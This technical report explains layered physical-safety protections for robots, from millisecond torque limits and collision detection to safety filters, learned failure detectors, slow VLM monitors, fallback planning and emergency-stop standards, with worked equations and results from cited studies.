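A robot can react to a hazard in several ways without waiting for a new subtask sentence. The fastest take about a millisecond and use only motor and joint signals. Slower ones also process camera images, so they can respond to a wider range of hazards. The table lists them in order of speed, with typical response times.

| Protection | Works from | Typical response time | A hazard it can't recognize |
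|---|---|---|---|
| Force and torque limits | Commanded motor torque | 1 ms or less | A light touch with a sharp knife |
| Collision detection | Joint positions and torques | A few ms after contact | A hand that the arm hasn't touched yet |
| Balance control | Joint positions and body motion | 1 ms per correction, tenths of a second to recover | A child standing where the foot has to land |
| Safety filter | The position of a known hazard | About 50 ms, plus the age of the position | An object that nobody has specified |
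| Learned failure detector | Images or a network's internal features | About 0.1 to 1 s | A task that the robot completes dangerously |
| VLM monitor | Images or video, with text | About 1 to 20 s | Anything that is over before the model answers |

### Force limits and collision detection

A torque limit is the simplest of these protections. Just before the joint controller sends a torque to the motor driver, it cuts any value above the limit down to the limit. This takes one control cycle, or 1 millisecond at 1,000 cycles a second. The force with which the hand can push then depends on its distance $r$ from the joint:

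$$F_{\max} = \frac{\tau_{\max}}{r}$$

If torque at the shoulder is limited to 30 newton-meters, the hand can push with 50 newtons when it is 0.6 meters from the shoulder and 100 newtons when it is 0.3 meters away, ignoring the torque needed to hold up the arm. To keep the force limit constant, a developer has to adjust the torque limit as the arm moves.

A torque limit does little to reduce the force of a sudden impact, because most of that force comes from the arm's moving mass. In the earlier example of a hard contact at 0.5 meters per second, the force would reach about 100 newtons even if the motors stopped pushing at the moment of contact.

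Collision detection compares the measured torque in each joint with the torque that a model of the arm predicts for the current movement:

$$\Delta\tau = \tau_{\text{measured}} - \tau_{\text{model}}$$

If the difference exceeds a threshold, something is probably pushing on the arm, and the robot stops or backs away. In the same hard contact, the force passes 30 newtons after about 0.8 milliseconds, and a controller that runs 1,000 times a second could detect this within another millisecond. The force peaks at 4 milliseconds, and braking at 2 meters per second squared in the time that remains would slow the robot's hand by less than 1%. Collision detection barely changes the first blow, but it can keep the arm from continuing to press afterward, which matters a lot if a person's hand is between the arm and the counter.

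The threshold can't be very low, because the model of the arm is never exact. If the robot holds a bowl 0.6 meters from its shoulder, and the bowl weighs a kilogram more than the model assumes, the shoulder torque will differ from the model's prediction by about 6 newton-meters, as much as a 10-newton push on the hand would cause. Both methods also ignore what the arm is touching. It is normal to press on a sponge with 10 newtons when wiping a table, but the same force on a knife can cut a finger badly.

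### Balance control

The balance layer of Helix 02 runs 1,000 times a second. A controller of this kind corrects a small lean by shifting the pressure under the feet, and a larger one by taking a step. For a robot that behaves like an upside-down pendulum, there is one place for the foot that brings the body to rest. It lies ahead of the center of mass by:

$$x = v\sqrt{\frac{z}{g}}$$

Here $v$ is the speed of the center of mass and $z$ is its height. At a height of 0.9 meters, the foot has to land 15 centimeters ahead if the robot is moving at 0.5 meters per second, and 30 centimeters ahead at 1 meter per second.

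Balance control can prevent falls that develop far too quickly for a new sentence to help. But the balance layer that Figure uses gets no camera images, so it can't detect a toddler's foot where the robot needs to step. The layer above it, which gets camera images and sends it joint targets, would have to keep the robot's feet away from the toddler in advance.

### A safety filter in one dimension

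A safety filter needs information about the surroundings as well as the robot. Many filters use a control barrier function, a number that is positive while the robot is safe and reaches zero at the edge of the safe region. Suppose a robot's hand moves straight toward a hot pan and must stay at least 5 centimeters away. If $d$ is the distance to the pan in meters, a suitable function is:

$$b = d - 0.05$$

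The filter doesn't wait until $b$ reaches zero. It limits how fast $b$ may shrink:

$$\dot b \ge -\alpha b$$

Here $\dot b$ is the rate of change of $b$, and $\alpha$ is a constant the developer chooses. If $b$ shrinks as fast as this rule allows, it follows the curve $b(t) = b(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, which approaches zero without reaching it. A hand that starts outside the 5-centimeter zone therefore stays outside.

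When the pan stands still and the hand approaches at speed $u$, the distance shrinks at that speed, so $\dot b = -u$ and the rule becomes $u \le \alpha b$. The filter passes on the commanded speed or the limit, whichever is lower:

$$u = \min(u_{\text{command}},\ \alpha b)$$

The table shows the result for a commanded speed of 0.5 meters per second and $\alpha = 4$ per second.

| Distance to the pan | Highest allowed speed | Speed after filtering |
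|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 1.00 m/s | 0.50 m/s |
| 17.5 cm | 0.50 m/s | 0.50 m/s |
| 10 cm | 0.20 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| 6 cm | 0.04 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| 5 cm | 0 | 0 |

The choice of $\alpha$ depends on how hard the hand can brake. It has to brake hardest when the limit first takes effect, at a deceleration of $\alpha u$, or 2 meters per second squared in this example. With $\alpha = 10$, the hand could keep its full speed until it was 10 centimeters from the pan, but would then have to brake at 5 meters per second squared. If it could brake at only 2 meters per second squared, it would go more than a centimeter into the zone.

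A moving hazard makes the condition stricter. If the hazard approaches the hand at speed $w$, the limit becomes:

$$u \le \alpha b - w$$

A filter that omits $w$ lets the gap shrink until the hand retreats as fast as the hazard advances, which happens at $b = -w/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 4$, a pan pushed at 5 centimeters per second gets about 1 centimeter into the zone. For a person approaching at 1.6 meters per second, the formula gives 40 centimeters, so the collision would already have happened.

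### Naming a hazard once and tracking it

The condition includes no language, so something else has to identify the pan as the object to avoid. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, uses a VLM for this. Before the robot starts, the VLM names the hazard from the instruction and a camera image, for example a glass beside the dish the robot should pick up. An object detector finds the glass in two camera views, and software uses depth measurements to fit an ellipsoid around it. The VLM does not run again during the attempt.

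Five more ellipsoids surround the robot's gripper, wrist and forearm. At every control step, the filter calculates the movement closest to π0.5's command that satisfies one barrier condition for each of these five ellipsoids. A tracker moves the hazard's ellipsoid using optical flow, which follows small patches of pixels from image to image. All of this runs on the same laptop as π0.5.

| Step | How often | Median time |
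|---|---|---|
| Name the hazard | Once, before the start | 1.15 s |
| Find it in the images | Once, before the start | 0.46 s |
| Update its position | Every 0.25 s | 3.1 ms |
| Filter the command | Every 0.05 s | 2.0 ms |
| Compute ten new actions with π0.5 | Once per chunk | 177 ms |

The filter's computation time is also steady, with 99% of calculations finishing within 2.2 milliseconds. This adds little to the time π0.5 itself needs.

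Agarwal tested the system in six simulated conditions with 624 attempts each. The hazard stood still, circled, moved back and forth, or moved away over one of three distances. When it moved, it traveled at 5 centimeters per second. An attempt counted as a collision if the hazard shifted more than a millimeter from where it should have been. π0.5 collided with the hazard in 65.62% of attempts without the filter and 27.27% with it. In the five conditions where the hazard moved, the average fell from about 62% to 28%.

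With the filter, the share of attempts in which the robot completed its task without disturbing the hazard rose from 29.35% to 50.43%, while overall task success changed little, from 62.93% to 61.38%. The improvement was larger for recorded contact between the robot and the hazard, which fell from 53.85% of attempts to 13.17%. A small real arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it, but it completed 11 tasks with the filter instead of 13.

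Guarding the forearm helps because a robot reaching for a dish can knock over a glass with any part of its arm. In tests with stationary hazards, the collision rate was 31.31% with a filter that guarded only the gripper and 25.19% with one that used all five ellipsoids. But in more than a fifth of attempts with the full filter, the robot avoided the hazard and then failed to finish its task. π0.5 doesn't receive information about the corrections until it computes its next chunk, so it can keep commanding a path that the filter blocks.

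When Agarwal varied the time between the tracker's updates from 0.05 seconds to 1 second, the collision rate stayed between 22.8% and 24.8%. It rose to 28.4% at 2 seconds and 30.0% at 4 seconds, which was about as bad as no tracking. Whether one update a second is enough depends on the hazard's speed. The hazard in this test moved at 5 centimeters per second, so it moved 5 centimeters between updates one second apart. A person walking at 1.6 meters per second covers that distance in 0.03 seconds, and covers 40 centimeters between two updates at the normal interval. In another of Agarwal's tests, an error of 5 centimeters in the hazard's estimated position removed almost three quarters of the protection.

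### When the label is wrong or out of date

A filter protects only the objects that it has data about. If the VLM names the glass and a child then reaches for the bowl, the filter treats the space around the child's hand as free and could steer the arm toward the hand to avoid the glass. Naming and locating a new hazard would take about 1.6 seconds on the same laptop, but a hand that appears half a meter away leaves only 0.31 seconds to react.

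The name can also be wrong from the start. In 6 of 624 attempts, the VLM produced a plausible phrase that led the filter to guard a different object. The tracker can also misplace a correctly named hazard, because it assumes that the hazard stays at the same height and hardly turns. Both assumptions fail when somebody picks up a knife from the counter.

In Agarwal's tests, looking for the hazard again at regular intervals barely changed the collision rate, which was 30.13% with repeated detection and 30.29% with a position that was never updated. To avoid jumping to the wrong object, the software rejected any new position more than 5 centimeters from the last accepted one, but this also excluded many correct positions. When the hazard was stationary, repeated detection raised the collision rate by almost 9 percentage points because the estimated shape varied with each detection.

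A home robot might do better to track every person continuously with a fast detector and use the VLM only to add less predictable hazards, such as a hot pan or a loose knife. The filter would then protect a child even if the VLM had not identified one.

The five conditions can also conflict, for instance if the arm has a hazard on one side and can't move far enough to the other. When no movement satisfies all of them, Agarwal's software carries out the original command from π0.5, so the filter stops working in some of the tightest situations. Agarwal presents the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee, and proposes safe fallback behavior as future work.

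### Learned failure detectors

Other fast protections work without a named hazard. A learned failure detector estimates whether the robot's behavior as a whole is going wrong. The detector mentioned earlier, from *SAFE* (2025), works from a VLA's internal features. Its network has only one or two layers and adds less than a millisecond to each pass of the VLA. It learns from recordings of entire attempts, each labeled a success or a failure.

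The usual measure of accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. Averaged over four combinations of model and simulated benchmark, the two versions of SAFE scored 0.81 and 0.82 on tasks from their training and 0.77 and 0.78 on new ones, which makes them useful but far from reliable. The developer can set the alarm threshold to limit the share of successful attempts that cause a false alarm, but the limit holds only on tasks like those used for calibration. A stricter limit makes the detector respond later.

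The features change only when the VLA processes a new image, so the response time can be longer than the extra millisecond. With the chunks in the earlier kitchen example, a new event could take up to 0.6 seconds to affect the score.

SAFE also learns from labels for task success, not safety. If a robot slams a bottle into the shelf and leaves it standing there, the run counts as a success, so the slam appears in the training data as normal behavior. This gap is serious because most successes in the SafeStage tests were unsafe.

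Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RC-NF*, use only recordings of successful attempts. Their software outlines the objects in the task and follows their positions in the camera image. A network then estimates how probable this motion is, given the robot's own position and the task. The anomaly score is high when the probability is low:

$$s = -\log p(\text{object motion} \mid \text{robot state},\ \text{task})$$

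The detector responds in less than 100 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. Zhou and colleagues compared it with three general models on simulated tasks where something went wrong partway through. The general models received one image a second. The table shows the AUC.

| What went wrong | RC-NF | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gripper stayed open | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
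| The object slipped | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| The arm moved toward the wrong compartment | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

The general models did no better than guessing when the arm moved to the wrong place. They date from 2025, and newer models may well do better. RC-NF also had the advantage of training on 50 successful demonstrations of each task, which a robot wouldn't have for a new task.

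In a demonstration on a real arm, somebody closed a drawer while π0 was carrying a ball to it. On its own, π0 kept going and failed, but with RC-NF the robot paused and requested a new plan. When the ball ended up back on the table, the robot returned its arm to the starting position and π0 tried again. The demonstration shows different responses but does not measure a success rate. RC-NF tracks the ball and the drawer, so a child's hand near the drawer would probably not change the score until the hand moved one of them.

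### VLM monitors

A VLM can judge events that a smaller network has no dedicated input for, but it usually takes longer. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, used GPT-4o to judge from video whether the robot was still making progress. The model took 14 seconds on average to answer, so Agia gave it only the failures that do not need a fast response, such as a robot stalling or smoothly putting an object in the wrong place.

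To catch erratic behavior, Agia built a faster detector that compares successive action chunks. If the robot's plan is stable, these chunks should contain similar movements where they overlap in time. The detector adds up the differences over the attempt and raises an alarm when the total is unusually high.

On a real robot that had to push a chair, Agia tested both monitors on ten successful and ten failed attempts:

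| Monitor | Failures detected | False alarms | Average time of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk comparison | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s into the attempt |
| GPT-4o with video | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Both | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

The two methods complement each other. In simulated tasks where the robot failed without behaving erratically, comparing chunks detected only 44% of failures, while using both methods detected 93%. But detecting a failure ten seconds into an attempt is too late for most hazards that begin and end within one subtask, and Agia says the system detects failures as they happen rather than predicting them. Disagreement between chunks may also be a poor sign of danger specifically, as it was in Liu and Thapa Magar's experiments.

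A newer model that answers in less than a second, such as Google's ER 2, would make a VLM monitor much more useful for pouring or for a slowly tilting tray, but the monitor would still be too slow for a falling bowl.

### Keeping a way out open

A slow model can still make the decision if the robot has a safe option left when the answer arrives. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone system built around this idea, with a fast detector, a slow language model and a planner that allows for the language model's delay.

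The detector works from a description of what the drone's camera shows. A small language model turns the description into a vector $e_t$, and the software compares it with vectors $e_i$ from earlier, normal flights:

$$s = -\max_i \cos(e_i, e_t)$$

The cosine is close to 1 for similar scenes, so the score is high when the drone has never been in a similar situation. The detector runs 20 times a second on a small onboard computer. It can't distinguish dangerous unusual situations from harmless ones, so an alarm starts a larger language model, which decides whether the drone should continue or go to one of several safe places.

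Meanwhile the planner computes a path to each safe place, and all the paths must share their first $K$ steps. The drone can fly those steps before it has a decision and still reach any of the safe places afterward. In practice it usually slows down and descends.

Sinha and colleagues simulated 500 cases, allowing 1.5 seconds for the language model to decide. In every case, the drone reached the place the model chose. A planner that prepared fallback paths but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of cases, and one that started planning only after the decision succeeded in 15%. The language model was the same, so the difference came from the preparation.

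They also prove that the drone will always reach the chosen place if the answer arrives within the allowed time and the drone moves as the planner predicts. The proof doesn't cover whether the choice is right. In a separate test, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning recognized 89% of the dangerous anomalies and raised a false alarm for 10% of the harmless ones. Without that reasoning, it recognized only 65% of the dangerous ones. When Sinha and colleagues timed the version with reasoning from the drone's computer, an answer took almost 19 seconds on average, far more than the 1.5 seconds in the simulation.

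Such a delay would be hard to absorb in a kitchen. To keep the option of stopping before a certain point, a robot that moves at speed $v$ and brakes at $a$ has to be at least this far away when the alarm sounds:

$$x = vK + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A robot moving at 0.5 meters per second needs 81 centimeters of clear space to allow for a 1.5-second answer, and more than 9 meters for a 19-second answer. At 0.1 meters per second, it needs only about 15 centimeters for the 1.5-second answer. A household robot could therefore use the method by moving very slowly while the model reasons, or by preparing places where it can stop and wait, as a drone can by hovering.

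### Going back to a safe position

SafeLoop, a more recent system for robot arms, tries to start its response before the hazard occurs. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLoop*, trained a predictor that receives three camera frames, the robot's joint positions, the instruction and the next proposed action. It estimates how likely a hazard is within a fixed period $W$ and how soon it will happen:

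$$\Delta = \frac{\min(t_{\text{hazard}} - t,\ W)}{W}$$

A value near 0 means a hazard is about to happen, and 1 means none will happen within the period. The predictor makes separate estimates for the robot's body, which may collide or get stuck, and for objects, which the robot may drop or knock over.

About once a second, a small network uses these estimates to decide whether the robot should continue, store its current position as a safe waypoint, or roll back to an earlier waypoint. Before a rollback, the software looks for a collision-free path and cancels the rollback if it finds none. After a rollback, the VLA computes new actions. Since most VLAs include some randomness, the second attempt may avoid the problem.

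The table shows the results for π0 on 24 simulated tasks, with 16 attempts each.

| Method | Task success | Attempts with a body hazard | Attempts with an object hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 alone | 59.4% | 20.8% | 30.2% |
| New actions from the current position | 60.4% | 16.6% | 13.5% |
| SAFE, then stop | 56.3% | 4.7% | 10.7% |
| SAFE, then backtrack | 58.0% | 4.4% | 9.9% |
| SafeLoop | 59.6% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

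SAFE did slightly better on body hazards, but its score often rose only after the robot had dropped something. Computing new actions from the current position left three times as many body hazards as going back first, probably because an arm that is already stuck can't free itself with a slightly different movement. When Lou and colleagues made the robot simply stop at every predicted hazard, it hardly ever completed a task. On two real arms, SafeLoop reduced hazards by about 78% across three tasks.

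SafeLoop makes one decision a second, which is slow for a safety filter. A falling object can land between two decisions, so SafeLoop helps only if signs of a weak grip appear well before the object leaves the fingers. Its "safe" waypoints are positions with low predicted risk, but their safety is unproven. Rolling back to one can't undo a spill, and a child may now be next to a position that was safe three seconds ago. None of the tests involved people.

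### When stopping is dangerous

Most of these systems end with a stop or a retreat, which assumes that the robot is safe when it isn't moving. This is usually true for an arm with a fixed base. Industrial engineers distinguish between a category 0 stop, which cuts the power at once, and a category 1 stop, which brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that a category 0 stop can make a walking humanoid fall, possibly causing more harm than the original hazard.

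A humanoid robot in mid-step has to put its foot down before it can stop. *Emergent stop for humanoid robots* (2006) describes an early method that let an HRP-2 robot stop within one step if a person appeared in front of it. The robot finished on one leg or two, depending on when in the step the signal came, and chose where to place its foot accordingly. Stopping this way takes far longer than braking an arm, and the foot needs a free place to land.

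Legged robots still need a lot of room to stop. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* tells users of the four-legged RBQ to allow up to about a meter for a safety stop on flat ground, and more on slopes or uneven floors. Melonee Wise of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics told an industry audience that humanoids lacked even "that easy big red button e-stop capability", according to Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*.

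A hot pan causes a similar problem even for a stable arm. If a child runs up while the robot is holding the pan, freezing leaves hot oil above the child, letting go is worse, and a quick rollback could spill the oil. A force limit may contribute to the accident if it loosens the grip. The safest response is probably to put the pan down on the nearest free burner. That takes several seconds, so the robot has to plan a path that always keeps a free burner within reach, as the drones did with their landing places. The slow layer also has to label the pan as hot for the planner before the robot picks it up.

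### Recommendations and standards

Google DeepMind advises developers to combine slow and fast protections. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model card for a VLA that runs on the robot's own computer, recommends three layers:

- an embodied reasoning model, such as ER 2, to judge whether an action makes sense
- low-level controllers for collision-free paths, balance and force
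- safety mechanisms designed for the particular hardware

The model card leaves it to developers to build and connect these layers. Google DeepMind tested the model mainly on stationary two-armed robots, and says that the risks of moving platforms and whole-body control are outside the model's current scope. A developer who put it on a walking humanoid would therefore have to investigate for themselves how to stop the robot safely.

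ISO is still developing an international standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers machines that need active control to keep their balance and could become unstable without power. In June 2026 it was a committee draft at stage 30.20, meaning that ISO had opened a consultation among the committee's members. It still needs a wider vote before publication. DIN, the German standards body, lists a European adoption project that began in January 2026.

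The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public and refers readers to other standards, such as ISO 13482, for household robots. A second part will cover how to integrate balancing robots into an application.

China is planning mandatory rules. Xinhua (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, reports that the industry ministry opened a comment period on December 3 for plans to write several national standards, including mechanical and electrical safety requirements for humanoids. The ministry is still asking whether and how to write these standards, so any binding limits on force, falls or stopping are still some way off.
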